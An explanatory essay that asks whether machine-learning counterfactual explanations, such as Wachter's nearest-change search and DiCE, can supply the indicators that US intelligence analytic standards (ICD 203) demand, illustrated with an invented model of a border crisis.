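# Counterfactual explanations as indicators that would change an intelligence judgment

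## What analysts must say about what would change a judgment

In intelligence analysis, an indicator, also called a signpost, is a development that, if observed, would change a judgment or analysts' confidence in it. An analyst who writes that a country will probably test a missile this year might add that fuel trucks arriving at the launch site would make a test more likely, and that the launch crew going home would make it less likely. Readers then know what to watch for, and the people who task satellites and run human sources know where to direct them.

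Counterfactual explanations in machine learning sound similar to indicators. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of a model's input, usually as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output. If a bank's model turns down a loan, the explanation might be that the same applicant would have got it with $3,000 more income. Intelligence agencies are starting to use models that score events and draft judgments, and they might use the models' counterfactuals in place of the indicators an analyst would have listed. Whether they should depends on what analysts owe their readers, for which US rules set three separate requirements.

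### Three demands in one directive

The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Their legal basis is a 2004 reform act, and the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces the standards to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The directive has nine tradecraft standards, three of which contain a sentence about indicators.

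Those sentences make little sense without a distinction that ODNI draws in standard 2, between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how sound the basis for that estimate is, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the topic. The two come apart easily. Anyone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and an analyst with one dubious source can put an event at 90% with very little confidence. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not mix them up. For likelihood it prescribes fixed terms:

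| Term | Accepted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

In an invented case, State A has massed eight brigades near a neighbor's border and withdrawn its diplomats. An analyst judges that State A is likely to attack within 30 days and puts the probability at 64%.

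Standard 2, on expressing uncertainty, calls for "indicators that would alter the levels of uncertainty for major analytic judgments." Suppose the count of eight brigades rests on one satellite pass through broken cloud. A clear pass that shows the same eight brigades would leave the probability about where it was and make its basis a good deal firmer. Nothing has happened in State A. What has changed is how much the analyst knows, and that is enough for standard 2. (The clause is broad. Because ODNI counts likelihood as a part of uncertainty too, an event that moved the 64% would also qualify.)

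In Standard 3, which covers distinguishing evidence from assumptions and judgments, ODNI asks for "indicators that, if detected, would alter judgments." The preceding sentence tells analysts to explain what follows if their assumptions prove wrong, so these indicators are most naturally read as signs that an assumption has failed. Suppose the analyst assumed that the diplomats left because State A expects fighting. If the embassy turns out to have closed over a labor dispute, "likely to attack" may no longer stand. But if the probability only rises from 64% to 70%, the published sentence still reads "likely," and it is hard to say that the judgment has altered. ODNI does not define how large a change must be to count.

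Standard 4, on alternative hypotheses, calls for "indicators that, if detected, would affect the likelihood of identified alternatives." Suppose the analyst splits the remaining 36% between a military exercise (20%) and a bluff meant to extract concessions (16%). State A then sends its neighbor a list of demands. The analyst might reasonably lower the exercise to 8%, raise the bluff to 28%, and leave the attack at 64%. The headline judgment and the confidence behind it are unchanged, but a policymaker deciding whether to negotiate would still want to know that a bluff had become more likely.

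So a single observation can satisfy one of these demands and leave the others unmet. ODNI also qualifies the demands in standards 2 and 3 with "as appropriate," but not the one in standard 4. This difference may matter little, because all three sentences say "should," and a general clause earlier in the directive lets agencies adapt every standard to a product's purpose and deadline. Still, as written, the demand about alternatives in standard 4 is the least qualified. A method that could find only what would overturn the main judgment would help analysts meet standard 3 but would not address that demand.

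ODNI has amended the directive since James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it in January 2015, but the amendments don't concern what analysts must say about what would change a judgment. One makes the analytic ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias and politicization, an independent post, and a later one requires annual training in the standards. The intelligence community's public page, *IC Analytic Standards*, dates the latest approval to June 2023, and *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), showed no successor in July 2026. Failing to meet the standards can have consequences. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised, on the grounds that they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations.

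### Where the practice came from

Analysts kept lists of indicators long before the directive was written. *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*, from The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, dates the structured version to the Cold War, when US agencies wanted early signs of Soviet aggression. The idea that a written judgment should tell its reader what would overturn it owes a lot to Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1993 to 1996. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he had worked on arms control, and policy officials had told him bluntly which analysis helped them and which did not. MacEachin promoted "linchpin analysis," in which the analyst names the assumptions an argument depends on so that a reader can see what would overturn it. ODNI still uses the word in standard 3, which tells analysts to state an assumption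 openly when it is the linchpin of an argument and brings up indicators two sentences later.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, included the idea in an eight-step procedure for weighing rival explanations against the same evidence, which he set out in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). In step 8, the analyst identifies milestones for future observation, events that would suggest things are taking a different course than expected. In step 6, which is easy to confuse with step 8, the analyst picks out the few items of evidence the conclusion depends on and asks what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.

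Both steps are about what would change the conclusion, but step 6 concerns evidence already in hand and step 8 concerns evidence that has not arrived. A counterfactual explanation alters an input the model already has, so it appears to belong to step 6, while an indicator belongs to step 8. Using a counterfactual as an indicator therefore requires a further inference. "The conclusion would differ if there had been five brigades" is about today's count, while "watch for three brigades leaving" is a prediction about what their departure would mean.

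By 2009 the CIA's own handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer*, taught this practice as the indicators technique, one of a set of structured techniques meant to offset the limits of the human mind. As summarized in *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, the analyst writes down the competing hypotheses and, for each one, lists the activities, statements and events to expect if it were true. The analyst then regularly checks which lists best match what has happened. Part of the appeal is that two analysts who disagree about State A can argue about a shared list instead of each other's judgment, and they agree on the list before they know whose view it will support. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) adds that an analyst who watches the same country for years may miss the significance of small changes, and that signposts set in advance help to catch them.

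For both Heuer's milestones and the CIA's lists, analysts start with hypotheses about the world, rather than a formula that turns observations into a score. They then work out what someone would see if each hypothesis were true.

### What makes an indicator good

The most compact list of requirements comes from *Indicators* (2012), a Pherson Associates training course for law-enforcement analysts by Kathy Pherson. It defines an indicator of some phenomenon X as a set of things that people can observe and that would hardly ever appear together unless X were happening. By this definition, a gathering of brigades indicates an attack only if brigades gather before attacks and rarely gather otherwise, and eight brigades near a border may well be there for an exercise. Each item in a set may have an innocent explanation, as long as the combination doesn't.

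Pherson names five qualities of a good indicator, which in the case of State A come to roughly the following.

- It is observable and collectible. Somebody can see it, and a source exists that would report it. A ruler's private decision to attack fails here, however decisive it would be.
- It is valid, meaning that it bears on the thing in question. A field hospital near the border has to do with expected casualties. A new hospital in the capital probably doesn't.
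- It is reliable. Two observers using the same method would record the same thing, which is easier with a count of brigades than with a "tense mood."
- It is stable, so that this month's reading can be compared with last month's.
- It is unique, in the sense that it points to one outcome and not to several.

The last of these is close to what other manuals call diagnosticity, which is how far an observation separates one hypothesis from another. In Pherson's course, analysts test for it by rating how likely each indicator is to appear under each scenario and discarding indicators that would appear under most scenarios.

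Pherson also insists that indicators be specific. The course's list for a hidden drug laboratory includes exhaust fans that run in cold weather and acetone bought in multi-gallon lots. These details matter because household fans and small purchases of acetone are common. The course warns about words such as "nervous" or "abnormal", which need a tangible definition before two people can apply them in the same way. A list also needs periodic review because assumptions go out of date and targets learn what their watchers look for and adapt.

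Timeliness is missing from Pherson's five, though the directive as a whole requires analysis to arrive early enough to act on. An indicator that appears an hour before the tanks move is nearly useless, however diagnostic it is. Slides from Proactive Worldwide (2019), a business-intelligence firm, rate indicators from 1 to 5 on diagnosticity, observability and timeliness. The slides are a modest source, but their sample table shows how these criteria can conflict. The indicator rated highest for diagnosticity and timeliness is rated lowest for observability, because only a few people know the fact in question. This conflict is probably common, since governments hide what would reveal their plans. An analyst who ranks indicators by diagnosticity alone will therefore tend to choose ones that are hard to observe.

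### When a model supplies the judgment

These requirements assume that a person reasoned their way to the judgment and can therefore say what it depends on. That assumption is weakening. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments and would compare drafts against tradecraft standards, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. The agency had also used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described as having no human involvement. That June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told a technology audience that good intelligence would always need good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow," according to the CIA's *Director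 Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026).

Two sets of rules govern this use. The first, Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaves staff responsible for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also keep testing their systems for unexpected shifts in performance and, when relevant, design and deploy AI so that staff can adhere to Directive 203. The second is ICS 206-01, a sourcing standard that ODNI signed in December 2024. Federal News Network reported that it covers both classification models and generative AI and applies to all-source analysis. Pangea Research explains in a guide for practitioners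 that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the analyst cites it in enough detail for a reader to judge its output, because a different model version, training set or prompt can produce a different answer.

A reader can learn from such a citation where a score came from, but not what would change it. Under Directives 505 and 203 together, the analyst must still name indicators, even for a judgment that a model produced and whose linchpins the analyst never chose. Nobody seems to have settled how to check this. Air University, the US Air Force's education command, lists the verification of language models against Directive 203 as a research question. Counterfactual explanations look attractive here because software can produce them on demand, by searching for a nearby input that flips the model's output, and because they are phrased as "if this had been different."

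A small invented model makes it possible to check the match. It estimates the chance that State A attacks within 30 days from four inputs: the number of brigades near the border, whether a field hospital is present there (1 for yes, 0 for no), whether diplomats have withdrawn (again 1 or 0), and an index of hostility in State A's press. The press index has a basis in real practice. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) advises analysts to monitor the rhetoric of foreign actors for signs that they are losing patience or preparing followers for violence. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, z:

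z = −4 + 0.3 × brigades + 1.5 × field hospital + 1.2 × diplomats withdrawn + 0.8 × press hostility

It then converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives exactly 50%. On the day in question the inputs are these:

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −4.00 |
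| Brigades near the border | 8 | 0.3 | +2.40 |
| Field hospital | 0 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| Diplomats withdrawn | 1 | 1.2 | +1.20 |
| Press hostility | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.96 |
| Score z | | | 0.56 |

A score of 0.56 gives a probability of about 64%, which is "likely" in ODNI's vocabulary. This is above the model's 50% threshold, so its output is "attack."

If the diplomats were back in their embassy and everything else stayed the same, the score would drop by 1.2 to −0.64, the probability would fall to about 35%, and the report would become "no attack." This is one counterfactual explanation of that report, and it closely resembles an indicator under standard 3, which is something that, if detected, would alter the judgment.

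The model is less useful for standards 2 and 4. It outputs a likelihood without a level of confidence. The score is 0.56 whether the count of eight brigades comes from a blurred image or a perfect one, so no change to the inputs can express the stronger basis for a judgment that standard 2 covers. The model also groups the exercise and the bluff under "no attack", so it doesn't give the separate likelihoods that standard 4 concerns.

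Even the match with standard 3 is inexact, because the model and the directive use different thresholds. As the score falls, the analyst's wording changes first, to what ODNI calls "roughly even chance," after a fall of 0.36, when the probability drops below 55%. The model's report flips at 50%, in the middle of that band, after a fall of 0.56. The wording changes again, to "unlikely," after a fall of about 0.76. A counterfactual search that stops as soon as the output flips will therefore tend to land at about 49%, where the model's report has flipped but an analyst following Directive 203 would still write "roughly even chance."

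## The view that counterfactual explanations can supply indicators

An analyst running a counterfactual search can choose the target output. Instead of stopping at 50%, the analyst can look for the smallest change that would bring State A's probability of attacking below 45%, where ODNI's term for an attack becomes "unlikely." This removes the mismatch between the two thresholds, and supporters of using counterfactual explanations as indicators can answer some of the other mismatches in similar ways. A more general argument, from philosophy, is that people who ask for an explanation of a conclusion mostly want to know what would have made it different.

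### Explaining by contrast

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?" by citing only the differences that matter between the two. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the "that", the thing that did not happen, the foil. In *Making a Difference*, he uses a famine in India to show how much the explanation depends on the foil. A farmer there may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may blame the government for storing too little food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why there is a famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there is a famine in India and not in other countries.

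The foil matters in the same way for State A. Governments rarely withdraw their diplomats for an exercise, so the empty embassy may explain why an analyst expects an attack rather than an exercise. It does little to explain why the analyst expects an attack rather than a bluff, because a bluffing government would empty the embassy too.

Lipton compares this kind of explanation to a controlled experiment. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If the only relevant difference between them is that Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains the contrast. Lipton argues that people would ideally compare Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without the paresis, but nobody can observe the latter, so they use Jones instead.

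With a model, anyone can run the comparison by entering State A's data, changing only the number of brigades, and running the model again. Being able to do this is probably the best reason to take counterfactual explanations seriously, although the comparison is exact only about the model, and critics begin with that limitation.

Ordinary people also explain things by contrast. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people tend to ask why P happened instead of Q, rather than simply why P happened. Miller also found that people rarely want the complete cause and expect one or two causes picked from a very long list, which suits a method that changes as few inputs as it can. But Miller found that statistical generalizations leave people unsatisfied unless a causal explanation comes with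 them, and State A's model consists only of statistical weights.

Another difficulty, which Lipton points out, is that a different outcome could have come about in many ways. If nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit. But if the match had not lit, the reason might have been that nobody struck it or that it was damp. A counterfactual explanation reasons in this second direction, from a different output back to an input, so it needs a rule for choosing among the possible answers.

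### A search for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed choosing the counterfactual nearest to the actual case. They were writing about European data-protection law and had in mind people whose loan applications are rejected by a computer. A lender can tell such an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant can use this information without following the inner workings of a neural network, which they cannot do, and the lender does not have to reveal those workings, which it would rather keep private.

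Wachter and colleagues take their definition from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows something only if S would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to "If q were false, S would not believe p," and treat q as an explanation of S's belief. They add that such a statement describes only what S believes, which may be wrong. This is less of a problem for Directive 203 than it seems, because in standard 3 ODNI asks for what would alter *judgments*, and a judgment is a belief. If S is a model, the counterfactual has the same form as the indicator.

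To find the nearest alternative, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, and y′ is the output the user wants. The squared term penalizes missing that target, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance.

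1. The user keeps the model's weights fixed. Training adjusts the weights to fit the data, while this search adjusts the data and leaves the weights alone.
2. The user picks a target, such as 49% for State A.
3. Starting from random values for x′, an optimizer nudges them in whatever direction lowers the total. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard program for training neural networks, and found that the choice hardly mattered.
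4. The user raises λ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the target.
5. Since an optimizer can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood, the user repeats the search from other random starts and keeps the best result.

The effect of λ is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose only State A's press hostility may change, and the distance is the size of the change divided by 1.2:

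| λ | Best fall in press hostility | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 49% |

At 10, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best "altered" input is the original one. At 100, the search gets most of the way to the target, but the model still reports an attack. At 1,000, the output changes. A fall of just over 0.7 is enough to reach 50%, and the search goes slightly further because its target is 49%. Wachter and colleagues had a similar result with a model of diabetes risk. They aimed for a risk score of 0.5 and got counterfactuals that scored 0.51, including one that set a woman's insulin level to 154.3. Before relying on a counterfactual, a user should therefore check its validity by running it through the model to confirm that the output changes.

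Brigades and points of press hostility have no common unit, so Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it usually varies, and adding up the results. If past brigade counts were 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, the median is 5. The counts differ from it by 3, 2, 0, 3 and 4, and the median of those differences, 3, is the MAD. A large change in an input that usually varies widely therefore adds little to the distance. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two inputs.

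### The scale decides which indicator appears

Suppose that brigades have a MAD of 3 and press hostility a MAD of 1.2. The yes/no inputs need a rule of their own, because an input that has the same value on most days has a MAD of zero, and nobody can divide by zero. Let a switch from yes to no count as a distance of 1. These are the shortest moves that flip State A's output by changing one input. The right-hand column shows what happens if hostility has a MAD of 1.0 instead:

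| Change | Distance, hostility MAD 1.2 | Distance, hostility MAD 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Press hostility falls by just over 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Two brigades leave | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Diplomats return | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a MAD of 1.2, the nearest counterfactual suggests that the analyst should watch the newspapers. With a MAD of 1.0, it is better to watch the brigades, although the nearest counterfactual is then, by a small margin, a mixture in which one brigade leaves and hostility falls by just over 0.325, for a distance of 0.66. The difference between 1.2 and 1.0 could come from calculating the MAD over five years of newspapers instead of two, with no change in State A's behavior or the model's weights.

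Wachter and colleagues ran into this themselves. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For a white student whose predicted grade was above average, the answer depended on how they measured distance:

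| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences, no scaling | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Plain differences, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

Without scaling, the search changed GPA by a large amount, producing a negative grade average, because a point of GPA counted as much as a point on the exam. It also gave race, which the data record as 0 or 1, values such as 0.9 and −0.4. The same problem would arise in the State A example if a yes/no input could take any value, since the smallest change that produced "no attack" would set the input for field hospitals to −0.37. To prevent such values, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the original case.

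A defender of the method can argue that its dependence on scale is an advantage. Wachter and colleagues offer the MAD only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task. They also suggest that a counterfactual's relevance may depend on how easily an input can change and how probable the change is. An intelligence agency could therefore build its own distance, in which a change counts as small if State A could make it within 30 days and a satellite would detect it. The nearest counterfactual would then be timely and observable. The arithmetic seems right to me, but an analyst would have to supply much of the tradecraft when defining the distance.

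### From one change to a list

An indicator list has several entries, and the method as described gives one. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the runners-up from the different random starts. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, went further and built variety into the search. Their program, DiCE, looks for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. The total it minimizes, which *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) writes out in full, has three parts:

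average miss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

The minus sign before the diversity term makes DiCE favor sets whose members differ. For two counterfactuals, DiCE calculates similarity as 1 / (1 + the distance between them) and diversity as 1 minus the square of the similarity. A fall of 0.70 in press hostility and a fall of 0.75 amount to the same advice, and their diversity is about 0.08. Pairing the fall of 0.70 with two brigades leaving raises the diversity to about 0.80, so DiCE leans toward this pair, which gives an analyst two different things to watch.

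Making a set of counterfactuals more varied can mean that some of them fail to change the model's output. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that 96% to 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on three datasets about income and credit, but on hospital triage data the figure ranged from 99% down to 68%. These failures are easy to catch by rerunning the model. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) extends DiCE by adding what experts know about the subject, which an intelligence agency would presumably want.

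Users can also restrict which inputs may change. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) notes that the public software for DiCE and for another method, Actionable Recourse, accepts such constraints. Lenders need them to rule out changes an applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. An analyst who distrusts the press index could hold it fixed, and the brigades would then come first on State A's list regardless of the scale.

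Which features to lock depends on the purpose. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025) argue in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* that advice to a person should contain only realistic changes that the person can make, while someone studying a model's behavior needs realistic changes but should not exclude those nobody can make. Indicators fit neither purpose very well, because the analyst cannot withdraw State A's brigades and only needs to notice if they leave. A sensible rule would be to unlock any feature that State A could change and a source could observe.

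Another way to get realistic changes is to take them from past cases. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, look for the most similar past case that turned out the other way. Their example is an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. A man of 80 kg who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over. An otherwise identical man who drank the same amount over an hour and a half is under, so he is a good counterfactual. A woman of the same weight who ate a full meal and drank 6.5 units over three hours is also under, but she differs from the first man in four ways, which makes it hard to learn much from her case. For State A, a good counterfactual would be an earlier standoff that had six brigades, an empty embassy and an equally hostile press but ended without an attack.

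Such cases are rare. Keane and Smyth compared all pairs of cases with different outcomes in 20 standard datasets, and in nearly all of the datasets under 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. The figure was 0.3% even in a dataset with four features, the same number as in State A's model. Treating numerical values within 1% of each other as equal helped only a little. The smallest dataset had 150 cases, and an archive of comparable border crises might well have fewer. Keane and Smyth's remedy is to find one of these rare pairs elsewhere in the data, see which features differ, and make the same kind of change to the new case. The resulting case is not a real event, though it follows the pattern of one.

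The closest match to an indicator may be a pertinent negative, which is something that must be absent for a conclusion to hold. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) borrows the term from medicine. A patient with a cough and fever but no chills or sputum probably has flu, not pneumonia, and the missing chills and sputum are pertinent negatives. The same paper uses "pertinent positive" for a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for the conclusion, such as the cough and fever here. According to *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020), computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, so the same software can compute both.

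If two brigades do leave State A's border, the probability drops to 49% and the model's output becomes "no attack." That output depends on the absence of a field hospital, since the probability would jump to 81% if one appeared. "Watch for a field hospital" is the kind of indicator a warning analyst writes. A general objection to counterfactuals is that they alter evidence already in hand (Heuer's step 6), whereas an indicator is evidence yet to arrive (step 8). A pertinent negative answers this objection because it concerns something that has not yet appeared. However, the model's input for the field hospital is 0 both when a satellite search has found none and when nobody has looked.

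Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic Counterfactuals (ONB-MACF)*, compare several of these methods and find that each has a drawback. DiCE's variety can come at the expense of the single best answer, and the program behind pertinent negatives doesn't restrict which features may change. Their list of desirable properties begins with validity, a word that has a different meaning for indicators. In Pherson's course, a valid indicator bears on the thing in question, whereas a counterfactual only has to flip the output to be valid.

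### What each method could do for the directive

Most of this fits best under Standard 3, which covers what would alter a judgment. With the target probability set just under 45%, the counterfactuals for State A are press hostility falling by just over 0.95, three brigades leaving, or the diplomats returning. Any of these changes would require the analyst to write "unlikely." DiCE could produce such a list, locks could remove the changes no source can observe, and past cases could show that similar changes have happened before. When the model predicts no attack, pertinent negatives could supply the warning signs.

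Standard 4, about alternatives, calls for a different model, with separate probabilities for an attack, an exercise and a bluff. Wachter's formula works for any of these outcomes. An analyst could set the target probability for a bluff at 28% and search for the nearest change that reaches it, even if an attack remained the most likely outcome. This applies Lipton's point about foils, since each alternative hypothesis is a foil and may need its own indicators. Keane and Smyth's approach would also work if somebody labeled past standoffs by how they ended.

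Standard 2 covers likelihood and confidence. The methods can find changes that would either raise or lower likelihood. If a field hospital appeared today, with all eight brigades in place, the probability would rise from 64% to 89%, or "very likely." Finding what would strengthen a judgment only requires setting a higher target probability. Confidence is harder to handle because the model doesn't output a confidence level.

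### Who recommends it

Two sources on intelligence work recommend something similar. In answers to questions from people who build AI systems for analysts, CREST, the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, advises supporting counterfactual or "what-if" analysis where possible. Analysts can then test how sensitive a model is to its inputs, and might also learn how the inputs interact. CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* adds that explanations should be interactive and, where necessary, give people information they can act on.

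In the method CREST describes, the analyst picks a change and sees what the model does, whereas Wachter's search starts with a chosen output and finds a change that would produce it. CREST's method is therefore good for testing indicators an analyst has already thought of, while a search may find ones nobody considered. But CREST's guide offers little evidence that either helps. Its only example is a loan applicant who wonders about cutting their outgoings by some amount, and it cites no experiment with analysts. It also warns, about another kind of explanation, that people are very good at inventing a story to fit whatever features they see.

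The other source, *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), is a research agenda on AI and threat intelligence by ten authors, mostly at Dutch universities. They want explanations that help analysts notice when something is wrong and explore "what-if" scenarios, but they do not name counterfactual explanations as the way to do this. They ran no experiment either, and they say researchers have done little to work out how to measure whether such explanations succeed. They also mention a claim that different explanation tools for cyber threat intelligence disagree about the same model.

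One problem they describe does support using counterfactuals. Analysts often have to build on findings whose underlying data they cannot share or even see. A counterfactual can disclose a single changed input without revealing the rest of the data or the model, which is why the method appealed to lenders. The recommendations are therefore reasonable, but they rest on argument and the analogy with loans. Neither source shows that analysts write better indicators with counterfactuals than without them.

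### A check on weak evidence

Someone who doubts that counterfactuals reveal anything about State A can still use them to check a judgment. Wachter and colleagues had a similar use in mind for loan applicants, who could see which entries in their file had made the difference and check them for mistakes. An analyst who does the same is carrying out Heuer's step 6, which is to consider what would follow if the key evidence were wrong.

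The model's "attack" judgment for State A depends on 0.7 points of press hostility, which is less than the index's typical deviation from its median. If the index comes from software that reads translated newspapers, and another translation would lower it by 0.7, then the judgment depends on a translator's choice of words. The judgment would also fail if an imagery analyst looking through broken cloud had counted eight brigades when there were six. An analyst can find where better evidence would help most by comparing the counterfactual, which does not itself measure confidence, with the known error in each input. Here, that evidence would be a clear satellite pass or a second translation, both of which are indicators of the kind standard 2 calls for.

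Comparing several counterfactuals can reveal a dependence that a single counterfactual would not show. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues imagine a loan model that would approve an applicant who had either $10,000 more income, or $1,000 more and a different gender. The two counterfactuals together reveal a possible bias. In the law school data, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race.

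If a counterfactual changes a factor, that factor affects the model's output, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a factor can also matter when the counterfactuals leave it unchanged. Someone who saw only the counterfactuals for white students, which didn't change race, might have concluded that race played no part. Similarly, none of the nearest changes that would turn State A's "attack" into "no attack" involves the field hospital, although it has the largest weight in the model.

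## The view that counterfactual explanations describe the model and not the world

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one output to another. For State A, it consists of every combination of brigades, field hospital, diplomats and press hostility that gives a score of exactly zero. A counterfactual search finds a nearby point on the far side of this boundary. Critics of the method accept that the point exists, but object that its position is a fact about a formula, whereas the danger of an attack depends on what State A's government intends and can do, which nobody can learn by running the formula again.

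Wachter and colleagues concede part of this with the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, since a different birthday would have removed it, but it has nothing to do with whether the person is honest. A counterfactual for a mistaken judgment still fits the wording of standard 3 but hardly serves its purpose. Policymakers read indicators to find out whether the danger is rising or falling, and a list of things that would change a mistaken model's output doesn't help them do that.

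Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out. Their method treats the inputs as independent of one another, which makes sense for someone checking a file for mistakes, because a clerk who mistypes an applicant's income doesn't change the applicant's age. They also point out that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. But they allow that counterfactuals from a causal model might eventually help experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment would move a patient out of a high-risk group.

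### One point on the boundary

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that a counterfactual doesn't even explain the model very well. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and would have got his loan if he had earned $35,000. His income might have no effect on the model's decision until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is compatible with both possibilities, and it doesn't show how much each input matters or how the inputs interact.

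White and d'Avila Garcez take their standard from the philosopher James Woodward. An older theory held that to explain an event is to derive it from a general law. In a well-known counterexample, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy. It follows that Jones avoids pregnancy, but the pills don't explain why. Woodward therefore requires an equation that links cause to effect and still holds when somebody changes the cause. The pills fail this test because Jones would still avoid pregnancy if he stopped taking them.

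White and d'Avila Garcez's program, CLEAR, produces such an equation by fitting a regression to the model's behavior near the case in question. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 26% probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to "married" raised the network's probability to 57%, while CLEAR's equation predicted 61%. CLEAR reports this gap so that a user can see how closely the equation matches the network.

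An analyst needs no such help with State A's model, because its whole formula is known. The analyst can see that each point of press hostility adds 0.8 to the score without knowing whether a quieter press makes an attack less likely, because the equation shows only how the inputs cause the score. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge this limit and distinguish their complaint from a second one, which concerns how the inputs came to have their values.

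### Features and actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that people make when they use counterfactuals as advice:

- A change in a feature, meaning an input to the model, corresponds to a definite action in the world.
- The training data alone can put different features on a common scale.
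- The decision can be considered apart from the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same over time, responds in one direction as a feature rises, and has only two outputs.

The scale problem already appeared in the choice between watching brigades and watching newspapers. For indicators, the first assumption probably matters most. Suppose a lender's model uses income and time in the current job, and the lender tells an applicant how much more she must earn. If she moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job falls to zero and the lender may turn her down again. If she waits for a raise, both numbers go up, and she qualifies with a smaller increase than the explanation specified. The explanation left out her time in the job because it didn't have to change, so she couldn't tell that it mattered.

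"Brigades fall from eight to six" is also a change in a number, and several events could produce it. Two brigades might go home, move to a stretch of border that the satellites rarely cover, or pull back a short distance to make room for artillery. The model's input would be the same in each case. A usable indicator would be "two brigades return to their home barracks," but the model has no input for that, so an analyst would have to add the detail.

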